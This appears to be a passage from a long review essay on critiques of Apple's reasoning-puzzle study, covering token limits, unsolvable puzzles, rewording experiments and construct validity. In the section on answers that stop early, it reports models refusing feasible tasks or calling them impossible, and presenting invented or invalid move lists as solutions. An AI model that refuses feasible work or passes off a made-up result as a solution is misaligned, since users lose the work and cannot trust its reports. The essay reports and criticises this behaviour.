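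In the first version of the comment, Lawsen nevertheless states that the experiments "systematically exceed model output token limits at reported failure points". Lawsen assumes that a model has to write out the whole sequence again at every step, which gives 5 × (2^N − 1)^2 tokens, but Apple's prompt doesn't require that. The formula also conflicts with the results, because DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which by this count need five times its token limit. Lawsen also misapplied the formula, which allows six disks in 64,000 tokens, not the seven or eight given in the comment. In the second version, Lawsen counts ten tokens a move, makes the claim about length more cautiously and moves the original analysis to an appendix.

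Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimate that each move takes eight tokens. They conclude that failure is inevitable at about 13 disks and that this matches the sizes at which Apple's models failed. Their arithmetic is right, but the models had already failed with far fewer disks.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move comes much too early for the limit to be the cause. With ten disks, it typically comes within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves, whereas an answer cut off by the limit would be correct up to the cut. They also dropped all sizes above 12 disks. Accuracy also collapsed in tests by Su and colleagues, who allowed only 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to eight disks, even though the limit never cut off an answer.

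The output limit accounts for the failures on the largest towers but for none of those at seven or eight disks. The limit could still contribute indirectly to an early mistake if a model predicts that the list will be too long and makes no serious attempt to write it.

### Answers that stop early

In *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2025) describes giving some of Apple's prompts to DeepSeek-R1. With ten disks, R1's reasoning text included the number of moves in the solution, 1,023, and described writing them all out by hand as "impossible". R1 then looked for a shortcut. Even with fewer disks, its reasoning text included remarks about how tedious the task would be before it started on the moves.

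In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Lawrence Chan (2025) repeated part of the Apple experiment and found something similar. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, explained the correct algorithm and then gave a wrong list without working it out. In Anthropic's chat app, Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to try. Igbinedion and colleagues later counted how often models gave up, and their results show that these were not isolated cases.

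Goedecke argues that at this point the test starts measuring whether a model can find a way around working through the moves, rather than whether it can work through them. Chan calls the behaviour evidence of good judgment. Khan and colleagues compare it to a person who sees that a problem is beyond them and sensibly stops.

Whether a refusal shows good judgment depends partly on whether the reason given is true. Listing the moves for ten disks takes about a sixth of the token limit, so R1 was wrong to call it impossible. The risk of mistakes would have been a better reason, since even rare slips add up over 1,023 moves. When Opus 4 refused, it at least told the user that there was no solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up an incorrect list and formatted it as a solution, which is hard to see as good judgment.

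Calling the refusal a choice also implies that the model could have written the list if it had tried. Goedecke admits that nobody knows whether it could, and suspects that further training could make a model persist. Chan suggests that models learn to give up from training on mathematics and coding problems, where working through hundreds of steps of an algorithm by hand is rarely a good way to get the answer. If so, giving up is weak evidence about whether the model could carry out the steps.

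But refusals don't account for all the failures. Chan saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet refuse from nine disks up, but in Apple's experiment the same model's accuracy was already close to zero at eight. In Igbinedion and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely gave up but still failed some puzzles it tried to solve. Goedecke, who saw the thinking of only one model, also accepts that the best counterargument is that models fail other puzzles after far fewer moves. River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 moves, which is short enough for any model to write out.

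### Puzzles with no solution

The original study by Shojaee and colleagues included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, in which six or more pairs must cross in a boat for three. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) explain that a boat for two can take at most three pairs across and a boat for three at most five, while a boat for four or more can take any number.

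The limit follows from the rule that an actor may be with other agents only if the actor's own agent is there. Whenever there are agents on both banks, everyone has to be with their own partner. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so it can then only take one pair over and bring one pair back, which makes no progress. To make progress, all the agents still on the left bank must cross together.

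With five pairs, this is only just possible. Three actors cross first, over several trips, and then three agents join them, leaving two pairs on the left. One pair brings the boat back, and the three agents now on the left cross together. With six pairs, the same steps leave three pairs on the left. The returning pair brings the number of agents there to four, too many for the boat.

Lawsen is therefore right about these puzzles, and Apple's scores for them are meaningless. Lawsen also claims that the models got zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but the first version of the comment gives no example of a model doing so. Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini River Crossing puzzles without tools, including one with five pairs and a boat for three. It failed all but the trivial ones and repeatedly declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". A model that does this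 may be right about an unsolvable puzzle only by luck.

In the third version of their study, Shojaee and colleagues keep only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They explain that six or more pairs need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the puzzle and makes it less suitable for testing planning. This understates the problem, because the puzzles they removed had no solution. But their main reply is sound. The models already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves, so the collapse never depended on the impossible puzzles.

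Some of these failures look like bad reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues print part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking about a puzzle with two pairs. It tries sending both actors over first, which is legal because both agents stay behind. According to the researchers' notes, it then reports a rule violation that hasn't occurred. Neither the length of the answer nor its format could cause that mistake.

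Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable River Crossing puzzles, ten times each. It had little trouble when the boat held two or four people, even with 100 pairs. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, and also used many tokens on four pairs with the same boat. The researchers conclude that reasoning models can solve very large puzzles of this kind, and that Apple's poor results came from the unsolvable ones.

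The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that has found the method for five pairs needs no further idea for 100. A boat for four can take two pairs over and bring one pair back, so everyone stays with their partner. Repeating this 98 times and then taking the last two pairs over solves the puzzle in 197 crossings. A boat for three can't carry two pairs, so the solver has to find a different sequence, with little room for error.

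The models Apple tested failed its three-pair puzzle, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a different model, solved it. Removing the impossible puzzles can't explain this difference, because the three-pair puzzle was always solvable.

### A program instead of a list

Lawsen's last objection concerns the form of the answer. Lawsen reports asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks by writing a function in the programming language Lua that prints the moves. They did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing all 32,767 moves would take about 328,000. Lawsen concedes in a footnote that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

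A program that does the job can be very short:

```
function hanoi(n, from, to, spare)
  if n == 0 then return end
  hanoi(n - 1, from, spare, to)
  print("disk " .. n .. ": " .. from .. " to " .. to)
  hanoi(n - 1, spare, to, from)
end

hanoi(15, "left", "right", "middle")
```

The function follows the usual plan, and the number of disks appears only in the last line. Changing 15 to 3 or 50 doesn't affect the rest of the code, so this request can't show whether a model can handle larger puzzles.

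Writing a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is also weak evidence of reasoning, whatever the number of disks. The program is a standard exercise for beginners, and Goedecke points out that the algorithm appears many times in the models' training data, so a model could reproduce it from memory. A better test would ask for a program that solves an unfamiliar puzzle, or one that finishes the Tower of Hanoi from a jumbled position, since the standard program only works when the whole stack starts on one peg.

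The request does show that these models can state the whole plan, though a failed list might suggest they can't. Chan adds that they can explain in detail how to solve the puzzle, and takes all this as a sign that they understand it. Failing to follow a stated plan for 255 moves is a different problem from having no plan, and Apple's scores don't distinguish between them.

### The dispute over tools

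Shojaee and colleagues do not let a model run a program to solve the puzzles, even if it can write one. One of their reasons is that standard programs for all four puzzles are probably in the training data, so a correct answer obtained by running one would show nothing about how well the model understands the puzzle. They compare this to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand because the teacher, who already knows the answer, wants to find out whether they understand the method.

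They also cite the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. It is meant to show that someone can use a tool without understanding. But the person in the room carries out a long procedure by hand, one step at a time, as Apple asked the models to do when it put the algorithm in the prompt. If someone can follow rules without understanding, then mistakes in following them don't prove that understanding is missing.

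Finally, they argue that a model that can't reliably carry out steps by itself can't be expected to write complex code. But Chan had already noted in June 2025 that models could often complete software tasks that take a person an hour, so being unreliable at long move lists didn't keep them from writing useful programs. Chan also asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when ordinary chat apps already let it run code.

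Khan and colleagues let o4-mini and GPT-4o, a model without a separate thinking phase, write and run Python programs for River Crossing. Both models solved puzzles with up to five pairs, including the one with a boat for three that o4-mini had failed without tools. They usually used a breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of one crossing, then every sequence of two, and so on until it reaches the goal.

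With 20 pairs and a boat for four, there are too many arrangements for such a search. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a plausible but faulty rule, ran it and presented the invalid result as a solution. o4-mini also began with a faulty rule, but it simulated the crossings, found the violation and switched to moving people in pairs, which works.

The five-pair result is about as routine as the Lua function, since breadth-first search is a textbook method and the computer does all the searching. The 20-pair result shows more, because o4-mini had to detect that its first idea was wrong and replace it. The tool alone doesn't explain this, since GPT-4o had the same tool and failed. Apple's argument that tool use reveals nothing about reasoning therefore goes too far. Still, the evidence comes from a few published chat sessions, and the rule o4-mini found is the easy one for a four-person boat.

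### Asking for a few moves at a time

If models failed only because the answers were long, splitting the task into short requests should prevent the failures. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with three to ten disks, ten times for each size. Each request gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of moves, and the next request started from the resulting position.

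Performance was not much better than in Apple's experiment, and Gemini consistently failed from about eight disks. Tokens per request also rose with puzzle size, then dropped near the point of failure. No single answer was long, so neither the output limit nor the length of the requested list can fully explain the failures or the drop in tokens.

This experiment looks like the opposite of the one in which Meyerson and colleagues got a small model through more than a million moves, but the requests differed. In each request, Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the rule for choosing moves and the previous move, and they used repeated votes to catch mistakes. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used prompts close to Apple's and accepted the model's answers without a vote, so one bad move was enough to ruin a run.

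Short requests can also make the puzzle harder in one respect. After the third move of the three-disk solution, disk 3 is on the left peg and disks 1 and 2 are on the middle peg. The position doesn't show that disk 1 has just moved, and without that information a solver can't apply the rule that disk 1 moves every other time. When a model writes the whole list in one go, its last move is already in the text, and it can follow a familiar sequence from the start.

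In a second experiment, two copies of Gemini took turns. Each received the other's latest moves, worked out the position from them and suggested the next few. This went worse, with trouble starting at four disks, a 15-move puzzle. In most trials the pair made only legal moves but went back and forth between positions without reaching the goal. They kept using many tokens even on puzzles they couldn't solve, so giving up wasn't the cause. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues infer that the models took the puzzle to be solvable, but token use alone isn't enough evidence for that.

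### Moving the disks one by one

In October 2025, Su and colleagues removed more of the possible causes of a wrong answer other than failed reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1, both with thinking turned off, moved the disks by calling a function. On each turn the model received its full history of moves and could write a justification, and after each move it received the new position. The program blocked illegal moves. People usually do better with this kind of help.

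The models' accuracy collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often returned to positions they had already visited, and with eight disks they repeated what they had done there about 40% of the time, although the earlier attempt was available to them.

Su and colleagues also compared the models' moves with the best available moves and with random ones. As the towers grew, the moves differed more from both. Confusion alone would have made the moves more random, so the models seem to have followed fixed patterns that worked only for small towers. Su and colleagues suggest that writing a complete solution may be easier because a model can draw on solutions from its training, which help much less from an unusual position mid-game.

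None of the four alternative explanations fits these failures well. The puzzles had solutions, each answer was a single move, and the program kept track of the disks. Looping with the board in view looks more like a failure to plan than a wrong peg in a long list of moves. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people also wandered for a long time in the monster puzzles before they suddenly solved them. The result doesn't directly apply to reasoning models, because neither model was allowed to think at length before it moved. Su and colleagues also ran each condition only once.

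### Slips in carrying out a plan

In the remaining, ordinary case, the puzzle has a solution and the list of moves would fit, but the model gets a move wrong while trying to write it. *A model of errors in transformers* explains such mistakes without assuming that the model's reasoning broke down. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter for writing the next one. Attention is slightly imprecise, and the errors build up over a long task. Once the total error passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong token.

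The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures how noisy the model is. The other, q, is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r c^2)),

where c is the length of the task. Accuracy stays near 100% while c is small and then drops quickly, because doubling c divides the exponent by four.

This may help explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell faster between five and eight disks than it would if the chance of error on each move were constant. If Claude solves 90% of five-disk puzzles, the formula with q = 2 gives about 3% for eight disks, close to what Apple found. This calculation is only an illustration, because the formula was tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and q varies between models and tasks.

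Across eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, the formula mostly fitted the results closely, though it failed completely in one case. A good fit is only limited support for the explanation behind the formula, because many smooth curves with two adjustable numbers can follow a drop from 100% to zero, and a version in which errors build up more slowly fitted about as well. The fit still shows that a sudden collapse can have a gradual cause.

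Whether such a slip counts as failed reasoning depends on what reasoning includes. Shojaee and colleagues say they want to assess models' "ability to understand problems, explore solution spaces, and execute logical steps". If carrying out steps is part of reasoning, every wrong move in a serious attempt is a failure of reasoning, and the second assumption is true of those attempts by definition. The conclusion then becomes a claim about reliability over long tasks, and it would apply to people too. Chan expects to make mistakes writing out the 1,023 moves for ten disks by hand, and would write a program instead.

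## Whether results survive a change of wording

Shojaee and colleagues gave the models each puzzle in a single wording. If models do better or worse when the wording changes, the puzzle size at which they fail depends partly on the wording the experimenters chose. The monster puzzles showed that wording greatly affects how well people solve a problem. To test whether it also affects models, researchers have kept a problem the same and changed how they present it to a model.

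### Rewriting a problem without changing its answer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, took the idea for their experiment partly from the isomorph research of Hayes, Simon and Kotovsky. They had a language model rewrite problems in mathematics, logic and programming. Each rewrite had to keep the facts, the constraints, the goal and the form of the answer, and it could not give away any result that the solver would have to work out. They used three kinds of rewrite:

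- **Decomposition** lists the smaller questions a solver has to settle, without answering them.
- **Typed reformulation** presents the task as a different kind of task, such as checking or planning.
- **Concept reduction** removes narrative detail, in three degrees, the last of which is close to symbols.

Eight models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 1,064 problems from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They answered each problem in its original and rewritten forms, always with the same instruction to reason step by step.

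On average, the models solved 56.0% of the original problems. If a problem counts as solved when a model gets either the original or any of the rewrites right, the figure rises to 83.6%. This gain of 27.6 points is a ceiling, because nobody could know in advance which version would work, and several versions give a model several chances. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of extra chances on GPT-4o-mini:

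| What GPT-4o-mini received | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| The original, once | 43.7% |
| The original, six times | 54.8% |
| The original and five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| The original and a fixed set of the three kinds of rewrite | 76.0% |

About a third of the rise from 43.7% to 76.0% came from repeated attempts at the original wording, so most of it came from the new wordings.

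Decomposition allows a fairer comparison because each problem had only one such rewrite, so there were no alternative versions to choose from afterwards. It raised average accuracy only slightly, from 56.0% to 60.5%. But the published averages imply that models solved about 12% of problems only after the rewrite and about 8% only before it, so the wording decided the outcome of roughly one problem in five.

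The effect of a rewrite depended on the kind of problem. Decomposition raised accuracy by 16.7 points on classification problems, where the solver chooses among options. Typed reformulation lowered it by 23.6 points on the same problems, even when the researchers chose the best version in hindsight. Concept reduction worked best on problems that require an explanation, with a gain of 33.7 points, though the researchers also chose the best of three versions for that figure.

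To test whether these patterns hold for new problems, Zhang and colleagues had a language model use them to decide which of another 1,064 problems to rewrite, and how. It rewrote about 19% of them, and accuracy on those rose by 11.0 points. Without the patterns, it rewrote about as many, and accuracy on those fell by 5.6 points. Across all 1,064 problems, using the patterns raised accuracy by only about two points.

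These rewrites have the same correct answers as the originals, but problems can share answers without having matching problem spaces. A decomposition also gives the solver part of a plan. In the Tower of Hanoi, the equivalent would be adding an instruction to first clear the smaller disks off the largest one.

Some rewrites may have clarified the request more than they eased the reasoning. One programming task was to add a tuple (a fixed group of values) to a list. GPT-4o-mini altered the existing list and failed the test. When the question became what the list should look like afterwards, the model returned a new list and passed. In a case where the rewrite did harm, the original question was how a typical person would judge the cause of something at work. The rewrite added detail and made it a policy-style evaluation, which is arguably a different question.

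A change of style alone seems to matter less. In *Creativity or Brute Force*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) took 30 hard mathematical brainteasers from the puzzle website Braingle and had OpenAI's o3 rewrite each story as a competition-style problem. They checked the rewrites by hand, found 24 equivalent to the originals and repaired minor omissions in the other six. All three models they tested did slightly better on the rewritten problems, but only by a few answers, and most outcomes stayed the same. Han and colleagues conclude that such rewriting does not reliably help.

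Each of these pairs is one problem in two wordings. The change is more like swapping missionaries for elves than like going from the disk puzzle to Monster Change, and that swap to elves made no measurable difference to people either.

### A famous puzzle in disguise

In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) used true isomorphs of two well-known grid puzzles, the Zebra puzzle and the Einstein puzzle, whose solutions appear on many websites. In the Zebra puzzle, five people live in five houses in a row. Each person has a different nationality, house colour, pet, drink and brand of cigarettes, and the solver uses a list of clues to work out who has what.

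Beyer and Reed translated the clues into symbols, so that "the dog owner drinks coffee" became A = B, and then replaced the symbols with new words. Drinks might become hobbies, so that the dog owner plays chess. Every arrangement in the old puzzle corresponds to one in the new, and each clue rules out the same arrangements in both. They made 19 versions of each puzzle, including a few that changed only the phrasing of the clues or swapped items for others of the same kind, such as azure for yellow.

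The score was the share of the 25 cells that a model filled correctly, and random placement would get 20%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle. Their scores fell as Beyer and Reed replaced more of the categories, and were close to 20% with all five replaced. Changing every item but keeping the categories had about the same effect. DeepSeek-R1 still scored well with two categories replaced but got worse after that. Scores on the Zebra puzzle were lower and less steady, but also fell as the wording changed more.

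### Memorised, or harder to process?

A drop like this may mean that the model had memorised the answer to the famous version and could not recall it once the puzzle was reworded. It may instead mean that the new version is harder to process, for instance because its words are rarer or combined in unusual ways. In that case, the model may have solved the original by reasoning.

Suppose a model scores 90% on a famous puzzle and 50% on its disguised version. Both explanations predict those two numbers. What separates them is a new puzzle of the same size and difficulty that has never appeared in print, in both ordinary and disguised wording. The figures here are invented:

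| | Ordinary wording | Disguised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Famous puzzle | 90% | 50% |
| New puzzle, if the model had memorised the famous one | 50% | 50% |
| New puzzle, if the disguise is harder to process | 90% | 50% |

If the model had memorised the famous puzzle, it should find a new puzzle in ordinary wording as hard as the disguised version of the famous one. If the disguise causes the difficulty, the model should solve the new puzzle easily in ordinary wording but struggle with a disguised version. If both are true, its score on the new puzzle would fall in between.

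Beyer and Reed included part of this control by also generating 4,250 new puzzles. The open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) did about as well on the disguised famous puzzles as on new ones of the same size, which favours memorisation as the explanation. But even the best of those models, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged only 34% on new puzzles with five categories of five items. With scores so near chance, any extra difficulty from the disguise could have lowered them only slightly.

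R1's mistakes are better evidence. When Beyer and Reed disguised only some of the categories, R1 made mistakes only in the disguised rows. The clues tie the rows together, so a solver who worked from them would probably make mistakes in both kinds of row, while one who remembered the published answer would get only the familiar rows right.

In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran more of the controls that can separate the two explanations. They used 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. A model that already knows the language can skip that work. GPT-4o, for example, correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh even after the researchers removed the information needed to work it out.

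To remove this advantage, they replaced the letters of each language consistently while keeping its patterns. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. A replacement can exchange one of these pairs of vowels for another, but it can't split a pair, because that would break the rule. The new problem then has the same solution steps as the original, symbol for symbol, which makes it an isomorph.

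The best scores fell from about 59% on the original problems to 48% on the disguised ones. Memorised answers cannot be the whole reason, because scores fell by a similar amount on five problems from the 2025 competition that were not yet online at the time of testing. The models' knowledge of the languages is a more likely cause. On the harder problems, the drop was larger for languages with more speakers, and scores on a Japanese problem fell by 59 points on average. Strange spelling alone should not lower scores more in Japanese than in a language that few people speak.

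But the disguise made the problems somewhat harder to process. Khouja and colleagues randomly gave 172 people either the original or the disguised version of six of the easier problems. People scored 5.7% lower on the disguised versions. On the same problems, scores fell 8.6% across all the models but only 5.8% for the reasoning models, about the same as for people. The reasoning models' drop on these six problems is therefore not evidence that they relied on knowledge more than people did.

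Rewording a problem can also lower models' accuracy when they can't have memorised the answer. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) generated random logical formulas and asked seven models to pick the correct negation from four options. The names in the formulas were single letters, film-related words or random strings of 20 characters. For the most deeply nested formulas, average accuracy was 66% with letters, 61% with film words and 57% with random strings. The models tended to abbreviate the long strings to single letters, which led to copying errors. Since the formulas were random, memorised solutions can't explain the differences. However, the differences are small, and three of the seven models did at least as well with random strings as with film words.

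### Easy puzzles that look like hard ones

Malek and colleagues also tested the memorisation account with the opposite approach, making famous puzzles trivially easy. In one of the puzzles, before it was changed, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The solver must work out whether they can all end up the same colour.

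They can't. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, and so would their difference. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and changes of three can't bring any of them to zero.

The easy version, which they call an "unpuzzle", starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one. After 15 meetings the whole island is maroon. The researchers made 97 such pairs. All ten models they compared did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, and o3, which did best on the easy versions, fell from 87.6% to 74.2%.

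For 64 of the easy versions, they added a third version with a new setting. For example, the chameleons become 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third. The table gives the percentage of these 64 that each of five of the nine models solved.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
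| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models scored 5 to 19 points higher in the new setting. The resemblance to a famous puzzle had therefore been lowering their scores. If an unfamiliar setting only made a puzzle harder to process, the scores should have fallen. The written solutions support this conclusion. In 38 of the 97 easy puzzles, o1 used material from the original puzzle, and 22 of its answers were wrong and followed the original solution almost exactly.

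Neither comparison uses isomorphs. The easy version is a different problem from the famous one, and the football version only resembles the easy one, with different numbers and 31 meetings instead of 15. Part of the gain could also come from clearer wording, because two language models wrote the new settings before people checked them.

People, too, can misapply a familiar solution. VanLehn describes an experiment by Luchins (1942) in which people solved a series of puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all by the same sequence of steps. When a later puzzle also had a much shorter solution, many of them kept using the long one. The long solution still worked, though, whereas the solutions that the models recalled often gave a wrong answer.

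### One procedure in two sciences

In *ISOSCI*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) looked for more distant isomorphs, drawn from different sciences. Their benchmark has 144 pairs of problems that share a solution procedure but require different facts. In one pair, the first problem is to find the pressure of 2.0 moles of gas at 300 K in 49.2 litres, and the second is to find the pH of a weak acid. In both, the solver recalls a formula, puts in the numbers and computes the result.

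The two problems match at that level of description, but their calculations differ. The gas problem needs only multiplication and division (2.0 × 0.0821 × 300 / 49.2, or about 1 atmosphere), while the acid problem needs a square root and a logarithm (giving a pH of about 2.9). The researchers call such pairs isomorphic, but the problems share only an outline, without matching sets of states and moves.

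The researchers compared models with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning corrected a wrong answer on at least one problem in 69 pairs, and on only one problem in 63 of those. They conclude that extended reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve facts, because better reasoning should have helped with both problems.

But chance could produce the same pattern. When the researchers switched reasoning on in Qwen3-32B, it solved 21 problems it had previously failed and failed 20 it had previously solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained eight and lost nine. Because the gains and losses nearly cancel out, they look like random variation, which would seldom produce gains on both problems in a pair. A model also can't gain on both unless it failed both without reasoning. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that a real improvement in reasoning might show up only on the harder problem. Their result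 is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning carries over to a different subject.

### What this means for the Tower of Hanoi

The third assumption is generally false, since changing a problem's form can raise or lower a model's score considerably. But none of these studies used an isomorph of the Tower of Hanoi or of Apple's other puzzles. The closest evidence is the test that changed the form by numbering the disks randomly, and accuracy still collapsed.

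Nobody in these studies tested whether models would fail at the same size if the puzzle took a different form. An experimenter could give a model the letter puzzle with AAA and CCC, lengthen the strings one letter at a time, and compare where it fails with where it fails on the disk version. Both versions would need the same number of moves at each size, so a large difference would mean that the limit of seven or eight disks is partly due to presenting the puzzle with disks.

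### When people meet the same puzzle twice

People often fail to carry a solution from one version of a puzzle to another, which psychologists call a failure of transfer. Reed, Ernst and Banerji (1974) studied this with missionaries and cannibals and with the jealous husbands puzzle, which is Apple's river crossing with wives as the actors and husbands as the agents. People solved two puzzles in one half-hour session. According to VanLehn, solving the first helped them with the second only if the experimenters had told them how the two were related.

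VanLehn also reports that the benefit ran only from the harder puzzle to the easier one. The structure of the puzzles may explain this. Any solution for the husbands also works for the missionaries if the solver ignores who is married to whom and treats the wives as cannibals. Wherever wives outnumber husbands, at least one wife is without her own, so the husbands' rule already excludes every position that the missionaries' rule forbids. But a solution for the missionaries doesn't specify which wife should cross. The match is many-to-one, as with the actors' puzzle, although VanLehn counts the two as isomorphs.

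The same thing happens with looser analogies. In an experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1980), people read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. They then had to find a way to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus recount that the great majority did not think of the story, but about 75% solved the problem after a hint that it might be relevant. They had remembered the story but hadn't connected it with the tumour. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) likewise note that people could readily use many analogies that they had failed to notice.

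When people connect problems unprompted, superficial features often guide them. VanLehn describes experiments in which Brian Ross taught several methods for probability problems, each with its own example. People later tended to choose the method whose example had a similar subject, even when that method was wrong. Making up another version of a problem can help people notice similarities other than subject. *The effect of spatial structures on analogical problem solving* reports that spontaneous transfer from the fortress story was modest, but that people did much better when they successfully invented a problem analogous to it.

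A person who works out the missionaries and cannibals puzzle and then struggles with the similar jealous husbands puzzle was still reasoning about the first. Likewise, a model's failure on a reworded puzzle does not by itself show that it wasn't reasoning about the original.

People and models may fail for different reasons. In the transfer experiments, people who didn't make use of an earlier puzzle had to approach the second as beginners, and they could often still solve it. GPT-4o placed the items in the fully disguised Einstein puzzle hardly better than chance, so it had lost more than the benefit of having seen the puzzle before. People had also solved the first puzzle themselves, or at least read and understood the story, whereas a model may have learned only the published answer. The errors differed too, since people failed to think of the fortress story when it would have helped,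 while o1 was influenced by the famous chameleon puzzle when it should not have been.

Giving models hints might show how far the comparison with people holds. Khouja and colleagues gave four models written solution steps for two of their language problems, and the average score on the disguised versions rose from 66% to 76%. But those steps supplied much of the method, and two problems is a very small sample. The hint that helped people solve the tumour problem was only that an earlier story might be relevant. In a comparable test, the only hint would be that a disguised puzzle has the same structure as the Zebra puzzle, and the model would have to work out which words correspond.

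## What puzzle scores can say about reasoning in general

The fourth assumption is that results on these puzzles hold for reasoning in general. A model could fail the Tower of Hanoi in every wording and still be good at finding flaws in contracts or proofs. Psychologists have long dealt with this kind of problem, because they have to infer traits such as intelligence and anxiety from people's answers to questions.

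### Construct validity

A construct is an attribute that a tester assumes people have but cannot observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the construct it is said to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) contrasts this with usefulness for prediction. An employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the score on a block test predicts something the employer does care about. Saying that the block test measures planning ability is a further claim that needs further evidence.

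Their main example is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose that people with high scores also strike their friends as tense, that patients with anxiety score highest, and that scores don't correlate with social class or career plans. Anxiety is then the better explanation, because a theory of anxiety predicts which of these correlations should appear and which should not.

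This method works only if people agree on what the construct is. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence may convince one and not the other. In the Apple dispute, readers likewise disagree about whether carrying out a long procedure without error is part of reasoning.

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), stresses that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test. Apple's Hanoi test may be a valid measure of whether a model can write 255 legal moves but a poor measure of anything broader. Messick describes two faults that can make an interpretation wrong, and every test has both to some extent. The score may depend on things the test isn't meant to measure (construct-irrelevant variance), and the test may cover too little of what it is meant to measure (construct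 underrepresentation).

### What else the puzzles measure, and what they leave out

Factors a test isn't meant to measure can lower or raise its scores. Poor readers who know a subject get low scores when the test is written in difficult prose, and a musician who happens to know the piece gets a high score on a sight-reading exam.

A model can lose marks on a large puzzle because it declines to write a long list or miscopies a row of identical letters, and it can gain marks on a small one because it has seen the solution in print. Enlarging the puzzle probably increases the losses and reduces the gains, since longer lists leave more room for slips and are less likely to be in the training data. A score could therefore fall steeply as the puzzle grows even if the reasoning required stayed the same.

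Utsho and colleagues chose the Tower of Hanoi partly because each added disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, so small errors compound quickly. That is a good reason to use the puzzle to test whether a solver can carry out a long sequence of moves without losing track. The compounding is a fault only when someone reads the score as a measure of something else. Messick similarly argues that skill at explaining mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers wanted schools to develop.

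Apple's four puzzles also never require the solver to decide which facts matter, weigh unreliable evidence or notice that a question is badly posed. The solver receives every rule and a complete starting position, and a program can check the answer. Shojaee and colleagues limit one statement of their findings to "planning tasks", but they don't apply that limit to their conclusion about generalizable reasoning.

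Adding more puzzles helps only partly. The nine puzzles Utsho and colleagues used cover arithmetic and spatial planning, among other things, but all have explicit rules and a clear goal. Models also ranked differently from puzzle to puzzle, which suggests that the puzzles don't mainly measure one ability.

### Looking for abilities behind the scores

Checking whether different tasks draw on a common ability takes many tasks and many models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, uses the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems on which earlier models did worse than the average person. The tasks include evaluating a logical formula and detecting sarcasm.

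Psychologists usually analyse such scores with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities, called factors, that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. In its simplest form, with two abilities, it assumes that

score = w₁ × (ability 1) + w₂ × (ability 2) + error,

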